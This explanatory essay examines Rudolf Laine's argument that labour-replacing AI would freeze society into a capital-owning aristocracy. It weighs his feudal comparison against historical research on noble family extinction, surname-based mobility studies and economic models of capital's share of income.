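# Rudolf Laine's comparison between pre-modern aristocracy and a society with advanced AI

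## What Laine's essay argues

In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, published an essay on what would happen to wealth, power and ambition once machines could do nearly all paid work. It appeared on his Substack as "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" and on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Laine concluded that whoever holds capital at that point will keep a permanent lead, and that nobody will be able to work their way up afterwards. He compared such a society to feudal ones, where a person's standing often came from something an ancestor had done. Critics have since asked whether pre-modern hierarchies were that fixed, whether today's owners would stay on top, and whether people without capital would lose every claim on power and wealth.

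### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Laine bases his argument on a more exact concept, which he calls labour-replacing AI. This is AI that does nearly all of today's paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work no longer earns a meaningful wage. He assumes that such AI will arrive and asks what follows.

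Laine uses "capital" to mean productive goods such as factories, data centres and software, and also the money that can pay for them. He uses "money" when he means money alone. He argues that AI matters economically because it lets capital replace more and more kinds of human effort. A firm that once paid an analyst can instead pay for a data centre running software. Many people expect governments to respond to the resulting unemployment with a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work.

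The dispute over the essay depends on the distinction between inequality and rank persistence. Inequality is the size of the gap between rich and poor, whoever they are. Rank persistence is the degree to which the same people or families stay at the same rank. Suppose the richest tenth of families own half of a country's wealth in 1900 and again in 2000. By that measure, inequality is the same in both years, but rank persistence is high if they are the same families and low if they are different ones. Laine writes about both, but his main fear, that society will become "permanently static", is about rank persistence.

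### Money would start to buy talent

Laine argues that a rich person today can easily buy buildings and computers but struggles to buy first-rate work. His main example is a pair of rocket companies. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started Blue Origin. SpaceX began two years later and employs only slightly more people (13,000 against 11,000), yet it is far ahead. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. The rocket example is weaker than Laine makes it sound, because SpaceX also had substantial money from outside investors, development contracts and launches. But the general point holds, since venture capitalists and corporate buyers pay enormous sums to get a handful of people, which would make little sense if money could produce equivalent people on demand.

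Laine gives three reasons why talent is hard to buy. Judging talent usually takes talent in the same field, so a buyer without it often picks the wrong person. Talented people are also rare, and many of the best care more about an artistic vision or a scientific discipline than about pay.

AI removes these obstacles mainly because it can be copied. Laine concedes that AI talent may also be hard to judge, because tests of AI systems are unreliable, but once one copy has shown what it can do, every buyer knows which AI to get. Firms that want a star researcher today must outbid each other for one person, whereas any number of firms can run copies of a star AI at the same time if they can pay for the chips. This ends the scarcity, and competition then drives down the price. Talented people also have aims of their own, but developers build AI systems to do whatever paying customers ask, within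 the bounds of safety training. An AI would therefore verify dull code that a brilliant human mathematician might refuse to spend a career on.

The same amount of money would therefore buy far more results than it does now. It would also buy them without the help of talented people, who currently take a share of the proceeds and sometimes end up richer than their backers.

### Most people would lose their leverage

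Most people own little and live by selling their effort. That effort earns them a wage and gives them leverage over employers and states that need their work or cooperation. Because the state needs its people, a strike in an important industry or the threat of a coup from part of the army forces a government to listen, and citizens can argue that money spent on them now will make the country stronger in ten years.

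Laine does not think UBI repairs the loss. It replaces the wage, but someone living on it has nothing to withhold if the payment shrinks. Whether states would keep paying anyway depends on their incentives. Laine thinks these have favoured ordinary people since the Industrial Revolution but would stop doing so in a society with advanced AI.

### The routes upward would narrow

A few people have always risen far above their starting wealth and position through their own work. Laine calls this outlier success and values it because people already at the top seldom push for big changes. He goes through the main routes to it one at a time.

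Entrepreneurship has become easier because AI tools let a small team do more without hiring. Laine sees a small chance that this will last, if AI systems remain tools and people keep supplying the initiative and direction. He thinks it more likely that investment funds will cut out founders and turn money directly into hundreds of start-ups run by AI systems.

Laine predicted that the era of human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end within a few years, because AI improves quickly wherever a clear signal marks an answer as right or wrong. Two years later, the forecast looks good in mathematics, which has the clearest signal because software can check a proof line by line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime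 numbers are distributed. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematics. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it had passed four machine checks by the next day, one of them with an independently written checker. Williams (2026) recounted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 20 November. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Yates (2026) suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the job of a mathematician may be changing as a result, since mathematicians have earned their standing by producing new theorems and this may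 no longer be the hard part.

People have not dropped out of mathematics yet. Alpöge guided Claude for months. In an article summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted that with OpenAI's release in October of hundreds of results, most of which took a single prompt. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to spend years distilling the proof into ideas they can explain. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written entirely without AI. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. The forecast also covered sciences that rely on slow experiments for feedback,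 and proofs are little evidence about those.

Laine supposed that anyone with enough money could run the star AI researcher. Alpöge's position complicates this account, because he had a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. A rich outsider could not have run that version, so a job at the right company mattered more than money. Alpöge achieved something extraordinary, though Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether a proof made with AI earns its $1 million prize.

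Intellectuals such as Keynes and Hayek owed their influence more to the worldviews they developed than to technical results. Developing a worldview calls for moral judgement as well as correctness, so Laine is less sure how AI will affect this work. He guesses that AI would produce so many ideologies that no single one would stand out, and that great intellectuals owe much of their power to the rarity of genius.

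Laine expects AI to affect politics less than the other routes, because he guesses that most voters specifically want a human in the job and because politicians write the rules about what AI may do. Still, AI might help newcomers by making campaigning cheap, or the most expensive AI might be good enough to help those who can afford it. He also thinks political skill may be most useful outside government, in organisations where few others have it, because once AI employees supply the expertise, winning internal power struggles will be more rewarding than knowing the subject.

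Laine argues that no newcomer has risen to great power through war since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a large industrial base. He mentions two ways this might change, neither of which he welcomes. AI armies might make coups easier, since a plotter would need fewer people to cooperate, although strict software permissions could make them harder. A revolutionary with cheap drones might also defeat an established army. Laine discusses religion briefly, comparing rising within a church to politics and founding one to the work of an intellectual.

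### Nobody would reset the starting positions

Laine thinks a society is unlikely to share out its wealth before social mobility ends, although doing so would at least make the frozen order fairly equal. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which argues that large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He then imagines a transition in which governments have passed UBI and nobody is starving. Countries and companies are racing to put AI to use, which takes capital, so everyone courts the people who have it, and redistribution never becomes the top priority. He allows that this could change if a new political movement spreads very fast, perhaps because people without jobs have more time for politics or because AI gives them a new way to coordinate.

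Laine expects even less levelling between countries than within them. Governments would find it hard to extend UBI to foreigners. They would also lose their main reason for admitting immigrants, which is the work immigrants do. A person's country of birth could then determine their prospects even more than it does today.

If capital buys superhuman work in every field, a newcomer without capital cannot beat an owner, but owners could still overtake one another. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) restated Laine's argument with a premise that would rule this out. He assumed that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's capital will grow at the same rate. A fortune a thousand times the size of another would then stay a thousand times the size, however rich both owners become. The premise has to hold quite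 strictly, because a difference of one percentage point a year in returns would double or halve the ratio in about seventy years.

### Three futures, and the ancestor at Bosworth Field

In the best future that Laine describes, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and far more static Norway. AI, like Norwegian oil, is a source of wealth that needs little human labour and benefits everybody. People live very well and perhaps forever, but they cannot change the wider world, and their ambitions are limited to social and political games among people they know. In a worse future, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power and form a permanent aristocracy, with membership fixed by how much capital each person had when labour-replacing AI arrived. In the worst future, humanity dies out, possibly over a long time, as the pursuit of power directs resources towards AI and away from people.

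Laine makes the feudal comparison when describing the good future, the Norwegian one. In a feudal society, he writes, the reason for someone's power would usually involve a long family history, perhaps ending with an ancestor who "fought at Bosworth Field", the battle of 1485 that put the Tudors on the English throne. In this future, the reason will be something that the person, or someone close to them, did before AGI, such as "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". Children are comfortable but still live in their parents' shadow. The comparison is about rank persisting, so it would hold even if the gap between rich and poor were modest.

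People like the uncle already exist. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quoted an estimate that at a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would hold shares and options worth an average of $62 million each. Smith put the actual valuation a few days later at about 80% of that, which would make the average around $50 million. A few years at the right company can evidently make a family's fortune, though nobody can know yet whether it will last for generations. The fortune may not even need to be inherited, as a medieval title did when its holder died. If AI ends ageing, as Alexander notes, the first owners could stay rich forever themselves.

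Laine bases his claim of permanence on AI's effects on labour and capital. He uses Bosworth and the feudal family only to help the reader imagine the result. Evidence that noble families rose and fell quickly would therefore make the comparison less apt without weakening his reasoning, and evidence that they lasted for centuries would not make his forecast any likelier.

Laine does rely on history elsewhere, and here mistakes would cost him more:

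- Gifted outsiders have often beaten rivals with more money. He needs this to show that money buys talent badly.
- Much change has come from people who started without wealth or power. He needs this to show that closing the routes upward would bring stasis.
- Feudal rulers gained most by extracting what they could from peasants, while industrial states gained most from educated and prosperous citizens. He needs this to show that good treatment followed from leverage.
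- Societies have almost never reduced inequality greatly by deliberate choice. He needs this to show that the starting positions would stand.

Laine's argument depends most on the contrast between how rulers behaved in feudal and industrial states, regardless of which families they came from. In describing the permanent aristocracy, he also claims, without giving evidence, that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its place because of its culture and that a future underclass will probably do the same.

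### Poverty and savings

Laine does not predict mass poverty. He imagines that the United States captures all the wealth from AI, that its government does nothing for the rest of the world, and that 1% of American billionaires' wealth goes to people abroad. He calculates that the billionaires' wealth would have to double sixteen times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. For eight billion people, this would take $4,000 trillion, so the billionaires would need a total of $400,000 trillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a sum by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, which he rounds up to 70,000. This implies a starting total of about $6 trillion, roughly what American billionaires owned when he wrote.

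This would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months, and about 375 years if it grew 3% a year. Laine assumes fast growth, with doublings every few months, and he warns that people could still be left without enough if growth is slower or if they lose their power in the meantime. The outcome also depends on billionaires being willing to give away the 1%.

Laine wants people to attempt something large while the future order is still undecided. He grants that his argument makes personal finance more important over the next two to ten years, but he does not advise readers to pile up savings. He writes that he would be sad if the argument led someone to take a job in quantitative finance, and slightly sad if someone with an ambitious plan went to Anthropic for the safe money instead.

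Many readers took the essay as financial advice. It opens by disputing the saying that "money won't matter post-AGI", which people often use to mean only that saving up for AGI is a poor plan. Laine told readers that he was not much interested in that question and that the opening had probably misled them. Alexander's reply ends, half in jest, with tips for getting a bigger share, such as index funds, land on Earth and authentic artefacts. A year later, Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) listed Laine's essay among the sources of a Silicon Valley meme about escaping the "permanent underclass" before it is too late. It told readers to stop worrying about this and do something worth remembering. To Vima reported a similar fear, that the AI boom may be the last chance to get rich before AI makes money almost worthless, whereas Laine expects money to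 buy more than ever.

Laine later added a note to the essay saying that some readers had misread "capital" as meaning only money, and that others had wrongly thought his main concern was inequality between people. He wanted readers to take away that labour-replacing AI makes human beings less important to production, which gives society less reason to care about them and entrenches whoever already has power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a longer series on that theme, includes a modified version of the essay. About a year after publication, Laine thought the Substack title had been the clearer of the essay's two titles. He also thought "AGI entrenches capital and reduces dynamism in society" might have been better than either, though he would have liked to keep "human ambition" in it.

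## How fixed were pre-modern hierarchies?

Laine's feudal aristocrat owes his position to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field. Historians once went further and held that birth settled a person's rank and almost nobody rose or fell. Herlihy (1973), in *Three Patterns of Social Mobility in Medieval History*, traced that view to medieval moralists, who taught that God had assigned everyone a place and that wanting to leave it was greed or pride. Max Weber, Werner Sombart and R. H. Tawney mistook this preaching for a description of how people lived. Carocci (2011), in *Social mobility and the Middle Ages*, calls the immobile Middle Ages a myth that scholars demolished some time ago. He places the truly closed hierarchies in the early modern period.

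A ruling class can last while the families in it change. Medieval Europe kept a landed ruling class for centuries, but Herlihy dates the feudal nobility largely to the tenth, eleventh and twelfth centuries and finds no evidence that it continued the older aristocracy. The house of Canossa, one of the greatest in northern Italy, began with Adalberto-Atto, a modest landowner who first appears in a charter of 958. He built castles on thinly settled land near the river Po, attracted settlers who paid him for protection, and eventually became count of Reggio, Modena and Mantua.

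The level of inequality changed as well. After the Black Death made labour scarce, English lords' incomes fell and peasants kept a larger share of what they grew, yet the nobility stayed in charge.

### How fast noble families died out

In *Social Mobility among the French Noblesse in the Later Middle Ages* (1962), the French historian Édouard Perroy counted 215 noble lineages recorded at some time in the thirteenth century in Forez, a county west of Lyon. By 1300, 66 of them had died out in the male line. Another 80 died out in the fourteenth century and 38 in the fifteenth, leaving 31. No more than five reached the French Revolution. Perroy concluded that the nobility lost roughly half its families every century and that a line typically lasted three to six generations. Halving the 31 survivors of 1500 once a century would leave about four in 1789, so families kept dying out at about the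 same rate while, on Carocci's account, hierarchies were closing.

The usual figure for England comes from K. B. McFarlane, a historian of the late medieval nobility. According to *Inheritance in Medieval England*, he estimated that about a quarter of noble families died out in the direct male line in every generation. At that rate, 32% of families would remain after four generations and 10% after eight. Perroy made a similar calculation from a catalogue of about 210 English baronies between the Norman Conquest and 1327, and found that only 36 stayed in the same male line for more than two centuries.

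Chance alone could produce these numbers, so they don't prove that the class was in trouble. Watson and Galton pointed out in *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874) that the families of ordinary townsmen died out too, not just those of aristocrats and geniuses. Some men have several sons and others have none, and a male line that dies out cannot restart. Suppose the number of sons who outlive their father follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the average is 1.4, then e<sup>−1.4</sup>, or about 25%, of fathers will have no son who outlives them.

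A quarter of families could therefore fail in each generation while the nobility as a whole raised more sons than it had estates. Herlihy thinks the upper ranks did have this surplus. In a Tuscan tax survey of 1427, the two richest groups of households contained a larger share of the children (36.5%) than of the young adults (34.3%). These children could not all keep their parents' rank, so he concludes that most medieval mobility was downward.

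### Where the land went

A family could keep its land after its male line ended. Under English common law, a lord's daughters inherited before his brothers or nephews, so a son-in-law often gained control of the estate. The last Beauchamp earl of Warwick died in 1446, and his infant daughter died soon after. The earldom then went to his sister and her husband, Richard Neville, who used its wealth to put kings on the throne and remove them. Someone counting male lines would record the Beauchamps as extinct, although the new countess was a Beauchamp by birth.

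Payling (1992), in *Social mobility, demographic change, and landed society in late medieval England*, studied how the plague altered succession among English landowners. Male lines often died out even in stable times, so a significant amount of land passed through heiresses. To prevent this, an owner could hand his land to trustees who held it for people he named (a "use"), or restrict who could inherit it, often to males (an "entail"). The estate could then go to a nephew or cousin instead of a son-in-law. Newcomers who had made money outside farming could buy land, and owning some made it easier to marry an heiress and acquire more.

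It is uncertain how many people from outside the nobility rose through this turnover. Some of the families that replaced the extinct lineages in Perroy's study were junior branches of the local nobility, or gentry from neighbouring provinces, who had married heiresses. Others had no known noble ancestors, and Perroy thought that peasants were the largest group among them. He was generalising from a few well-documented cases, in a district where little except birth divided a peasant from a poor squire. Carocci notes that regional studies of the English gentry and aristocracy have found few cases of lasting social ascent.

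The weakness of individual families can also help their class outlive them. In Jennifer Kermode's account of the merchants of York, Beverley and Hull, families were so vulnerable that they intermarried to protect their power as a group, which held the class together. Liddy discusses her work in *Family, lineage and dynasty in the late medieval city*, though he disputes the old view that leading families in English towns rarely lasted beyond three generations, and thinks historians have neglected the family roots of urban power.

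Laine's example fits this record fairly well. He imagines someone boasting of a great-great-grandfather, and four generations is well within Perroy's range for how long a noble line lasted. A medieval lord's power often did come from an ancestor, but usually a fairly recent one.

### Winners and losers at Bosworth

Thomas Stanley, Henry Tudor's stepfather, was already a powerful lord. He kept his troops out of the fighting at Bosworth while his brother's men charged in for Henry, and Henry made him Earl of Derby that autumn. *Was there ever a Ruling Class*, a study of English social mobility by the economic historian Gregory Clark (2010), opens with Stanley's descendants. The fourteenth earl was prime minister three times, and the nineteenth has a house in 2,500 acres outside Liverpool. Clark traces the family back to a landowner in the Domesday survey, so it had been rising long before the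 battle.

Even this line survived only through a distant cousin, who inherited the earldom when the tenth earl died in 1736 with no surviving children. The Isle of Man, which the Stanleys had ruled for three centuries, passed through a female line to the dukes of Atholl.

John Howard, Duke of Norfolk, died at Bosworth fighting for Richard III. He had held the dukedom for only two years, and his claim to it came through his mother, whose family, the Mowbrays, had held it until their male line died out. Parliament then attainted Howard and his son Thomas, stripping them of their titles and lands, and Thomas went to the Tower of London. Henry VII released him in 1489 and returned his earldom of Surrey. In 1514, after Thomas had beaten the Scots at Flodden, Henry VIII restored the dukedom. The Howards lost it twice more under the Tudors and recovered it both times, and they still hold it.

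Both families have kept high rank for more than five centuries, which supports Laine's picture. But the battle decided less than his example implies, since the losing side regained its standing within thirty years.

Families like the Stanleys, which Clark calls rare exceptions, are also famous partly because they survived. Henry VII's uncle Jasper Tudor became Duke of Bedford in 1485 and died ten years later without a legitimate child. The Earl of Oxford, who led Henry's vanguard, came from a family whose earldom ended in 1703. The Tudor dynasty ended in 1603. Judging feudal permanence by the people who can still name an ancestor at Bosworth leaves out the lines that died out.

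### Clark's surnames

Clark tried to get round this bias by following surnames. English children have usually taken their father's surname since the Middle Ages, and by 1381 nearly everyone had one. If a surname is unusually common among Oxford and Cambridge students or rich people in one century, its later share of the same groups shows how fast that advantage faded. Clark (2022), in *Social mobility in the UK, as revealed by research on surnames*, adds that erratic spelling and immigration created many rare surnames, whose few holders might by chance be rich or poor at a particular time.

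Clark concluded in 2010 that five or six generations erased most of an initial advantage or disadvantage. This was slower than conventional studies of parents and children imply, but as fast in the Middle Ages as it is now. He later used family trees in *The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023), which compared relatives in a lineage of 422,374 English people who lived between 1600 and 2022. The correlation in their social status fell only to 0.79 of its previous value with each generation, so even fourth cousins were detectably alike. The pattern was the same in 2022 as in pre-industrial England. *Measuring Mobility* (Clark, Cummins and Curtis, 2022) also found that the persistence of occupational status barely changed between 1837 and 2021.

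If Clark is right, medieval England was no more closed than modern England. The finding also counts against the idea that industrial economies opened society because they needed talent from every class, which might seem to support Laine. Clark finds that free schooling and the decline of nepotism made no difference to how far rank persisted across generations. These changes may still have made life better at every rank, and Laine's argument about leverage depends on how states treated people, which Clark did not measure.

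Clark does find long-lasting hierarchies where ethnic or religious barriers limit marriage between groups. In Chile, people with indigenous surnames have remained at the bottom since the Spanish conquest of 1541. A society divided by conquest therefore looks like a better model for a permanent aristocracy than feudal England. In India, a less extreme case, Clark finds no permanent classes over the last 150 years, despite the caste system, but much slower mobility than in England. In 1870, nearly 10% of the Indian elite in Bengal had the Brahmin surname Muckerji. By 2010, the name's share of the elite in Calcutta was down to 3.4%, still well above its 0.9% share of the city's population.

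Historians and social scientists have raised several objections to Clark's work. Brown, in *The Fear of Downward Social Mobility in Late Medieval England*, points out that a place at Oxford or Cambridge did not mean the same thing in the thirteenth century as in the twentieth. A surname's share of students may therefore measure different things in different periods, which weakens the claim that medieval and modern mobility were equal.

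In 2018 the sociologist Florencia Torche and the economist Alejandro Corvalan also objected that Clark's surname averages capture differences between groups and can badly misstate mobility among individuals. A simulation in Clark's own draft shows how groups can mislead. It models a society of two hidden classes, where a parent's income affects a child's only through class. A researcher who pools everyone finds a persistence of 0.5, however many generations pass. The objection has less force against Clark's later study, which compares individual relatives, but that study begins only in 1600 and cannot support his medieval claim.

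The sharpest disagreement is over why status persists, though the measured persistence is the same whatever the cause. Clark found that the correlations match a simple model in which people inherit status genetically and marry others much like themselves. Critics including the geneticist Sasha Gusev accused him of "hereditarian fallacies". Clark replied in *Hereditarian Fallacies* (2025) that the patterns fit genetic inheritance but not cultural transmission. Relatives also share money, schools and connections, so a good fit to a genetic model is weak evidence that genes are the cause.

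Laine's forecast depends on whether inherited ability has been the main source of success. If it has, AI that makes human ability economically worthless would remove both the source of the advantage and the reason it fades. English history would then be a poor guide to how long fortunes last. Wealth may already be passed down differently from other advantages. *Matriline versus Patriline*, a study of 426,552 people in England, found that mothers and fathers predicted most of their children's outcomes equally well from 1754 to 2023, except for wealth, which depended much more on the father's line.

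### What "extinct" mobility would require

Laine writes that social mobility would be "extinct". Clark's basic equation shows how far that is from anything in the English record:

y<sub>n+1</sub> = a + b·y<sub>n</sub> + u

Here y<sub>n</sub> is the logarithm of a family's wealth or income in generation n, a is a constant that fixes the average, and u is luck. The persistence rate b is the average share of a family's advantage that passes from one generation to the next. After n generations, a share b<sup>n</sup> of the original advantage is left. The last column below is for a family that starts with 1,000 times the average fortune.

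| Persistence per generation | Advantage left after 3 generations | After 10 generations | Typical fortune after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (within the range of conventional estimates) | 13% | 0.1% | about average |
| 0.75 | 42% | 6% | 1.5 times average |
| 0.79 (Clark's later study) | 49% | 9% | 1.9 times average |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | about 520 times average |

At a persistence of 0.99, half of an advantage would last for 69 generations, or around 2,000 years. Even Clark's estimates of persistence, which are high for the field, are far below 0.99.

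When the spread of fortunes is stable, inheritance explains a share b<sup>2</sup> of the differences between families, and luck explains the rest. Inheritance's share is 56% at a persistence of 0.75 and 98% at 0.99. To freeze the order, AI would therefore have to remove nearly all the luck from existing owners' fortunes, as well as stop newcomers.

### Did the feudal underclass accept its place?

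Laine also claims that the feudal underclass mostly accepted its world order because of its culture. The number of revolts makes this doubtful. In *Lust for Liberty* (2006), the historian Samuel Cohn collected accounts of more than a thousand popular revolts in Italy, France and Flanders between 1200 and 1425. He found that most were about political rights and few about food or rents. Many of the rebels were townspeople, however, and Laine's claim is more plausible for peasants living under a lord.

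English peasants rebelled in 1381. They burned manorial records and demanded an end to serfdom, but professed loyalty to the young Richard II. Brown quotes a sermon from the same century which complains that there is "scarcely a villein today who is satisfied with his lot" (a villein was an unfree peasant). But preachers had their own reasons for saying so, and Carocci warns that historians may have relied too much on elite complaints about upstarts.

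Periods without revolt are also hard to interpret. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes poor villagers who deferred to landowners in public but mocked them in private, worked slowly and stole small amounts of grain. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished believing that a hierarchy is just from believing that it is inevitable, and argued that outsiders often mistake resignation or caution for consent. His argument is difficult to test on medieval peasants, who left few records of their private conversations, and some of them were surely content. Still, "mostly put up with" is easier to defend than "mostly accepted". Hidden resistance would also achieve less in Laine's future, since slow work harms a landlord only if he needs the work.

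### Which causes of turnover could continue

War once killed many nobles. Cummins (2014), in *Longevity and the Rise of the West*, analysed the ages at death of 121,524 European nobles between 800 and 1800 and identified battles by finding days on which improbably many of them died. Eighty-eight died on the day of Flodden. About 30% of noble men died in battle before 1550 and fewer than 5% did afterwards, so such deaths had become much less common long before industrialisation. The owners of data centres have little reason to fight in person, although a war could still destroy their property or the state that protects it.

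Forfeiture could easily continue in a society with advanced AI, since it takes only a government strong enough to seize its enemies' property and reward its friends. Laine thinks AI might also make coups easier. The Howards' history suggests that owners would then rise and fall through politics, and that people outside the elite would benefit little.

Dying without heirs would matter less than it did for pre-modern aristocrats. Owners can now leave capital to a daughter, a friend or a foundation, and if AI ends ageing they may not need to leave it to anyone. English lords kept their estates whole by favouring the eldest son, whereas many modern families split a fortune among all the children. Splitting a fortune would lower each heir's rank, but it would not by itself allow outsiders to become owners. Owners may also find ways to prevent such splits. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell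 suggests that the shocks which reset fortunes could disappear if ancestors gain more control over what they leave behind.

Even if places opened at the top, people from below would need a way to reach them. Medieval newcomers mostly rose through fighting, trade or service to a lord, and Laine expects AI to close the modern equivalents. He leaves marriage off his list of routes upward, although it requires no marketable skill and brought many medieval families their land. Clark considers marriage between ranks the main reason English elites never lasted. If the owners of capital married only one another, they would come much closer to the permanence Laine fears.

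## Would today's owners of capital keep their lead?

Even if the routes upward closed, today's owners would stay on top only if their capital kept pace with an economy that AI was transforming. The strongest economic case that it would is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

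### Hammers, hands and robots

Capital and labour are "gross complements" if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of total income, and "gross substitutes" if it raises that share. For example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. When the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, and workers become scarcer relative to hammers, so wages rise. Suppose the stock of capital grows by 10%. The owners' total income falls by 6.5% if each unit then earns 15% less, but rises by 7.8% if each unit earns only 2% less.

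Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have been complements so far, which has stopped accumulation alone from making inequality spiral. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that the two are complements in the United States. Full automation would end this complementarity. They define it as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, because they would not need human workers, and the owners' share of income would approach 100%.

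Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that capital's share of income can keep rising without reaching 100%. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital outgrows labour for ever. For capital to outgrow labour for ever, its return must always cover depreciation and still leave enough to persuade people to save. Rapid progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70%. Laine's argument assumes that work no longer earns a meaningful wage, so Albrecht's objection is mainly about whether that will happen, and how long people could save from their wages before it did.

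Recent American figures point in the direction Laine expects. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, but Trammell and Patel note that it has recently reached as much as 44% among American businesses outside farming.

This series covers only part of the economy, however, and capital's share of the whole economy has been lower and flatter. In June 2026 Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel that changes in accounting may explain the apparent decline in labour's share over recent decades. Labour's share also doesn't show whether the same people own the capital from year to year. In the same conversation, Trammell looked for automation along whole supply chains, counting the labour that goes into making the machines as well as the labour that operates them. By this measure, capital's share in American computers and electronics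 has held steady at around 50%, so even this industry is far from full automation.

### When the gap would hold and when it would widen

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to stabilise under full automation if everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same proportion of their income, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to their wealth. They suggest it would stabilise at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

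They expect the gap to widen instead, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Small investors cannot buy into most private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and a cheap house does not help make robots. Access may improve, though. Trammell told Patel that he expected the leading AI companies to go public soon, and Anthropic went public five months later.

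Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up with rich ones. Over about the past 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich countries, because imported machines and methods make their underused labour much more productive. If labour no longer matters, this way of catching up disappears.

New companies currently disrupt old fortunes by taking customers from established firms, and their founders and early employees own much of the resulting wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Laine similarly predicts that investors will no longer need human founders.

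Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had reached a similar conclusion about a decade earlier. He asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has so little predictable effect on the world now. He answered that people are the most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. An investor, however, can own machines and the machines they build.

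Even so, "frozen" is too strong a word for this future. Suppose two owners both earn 10% a year, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends half. Even if the spender started with a thousand times as much, the saver would overtake them in about 150 years. If returns were 100% a year, it would take 24 years.

Attitudes to risk would also change which owners are richest. Trammell and Patel expect the winners to invest roughly by the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake to make your wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake a fifth of your wealth. Your wealth then typically grows by 2% a round. If you stake half, it typically shrinks by about 3% a round, even though every bet is in your favour.

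These differences would let some owners overtake others but would do little for someone with nothing to invest. An owner who squandered a fortune could never earn it back, so families would have good reason to tie up their wealth in trusts.

### How Britain's landowners lost their lead

Seven months before Laine's essay, Beren Millidge used aristocracy to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he pointed out that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. They seemed ideally placed to provide the huge investment that new industries needed, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, often peacefully.

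Millidge gives five reasons why this happened and why it could happen again. The most basic reason is that the form of capital changed. Factories and railways could earn more than farmland and expand much further, so industrialists who started with less overtook the landowners. AI could shift returns in the same way, towards computing power or assets nobody has thought of yet.

The landowners could have protected themselves by buying a share of everything new, but Millidge thinks this is hard to do. Most of the growth came from new firms, and many industrialists started with a small loan and used their profits to expand, without selling shares. Index funds still miss most start-ups. Patel gives a similar explanation for why the Rockefellers' heirs don't own everything.

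Owners also struggle to charge each user what their property is worth to that user. Millidge argues that feudal landlords came close, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. This overstates how much landlords could take, since English peasants kept more of their crops after the Black Death. But his contrast with industry is plausible. An industrialist knew better than the landlord what a factory on that field would earn, and kept much of the extra income. This is value leakage, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers rather than to existing owners of capital.

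Ownership also brings less control than it seems to. Managers know their business far better than a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies does. Millidge thinks that if AI managers worked faster than people could follow, people could lose practical control well before they lost ownership.

Economic historians broadly agree with Laine about the outcome. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, ask why industrialists rose from the middle classes when a rich and educated elite looked better placed to profit. In their model, families who lived by skill and effort taught their children patience and hard work, while families who lived on rents developed a taste for leisure. If that is right, the British case is a poor guide to a society with advanced AI, because an idle heir could pay for AI to do the work diligently for him.

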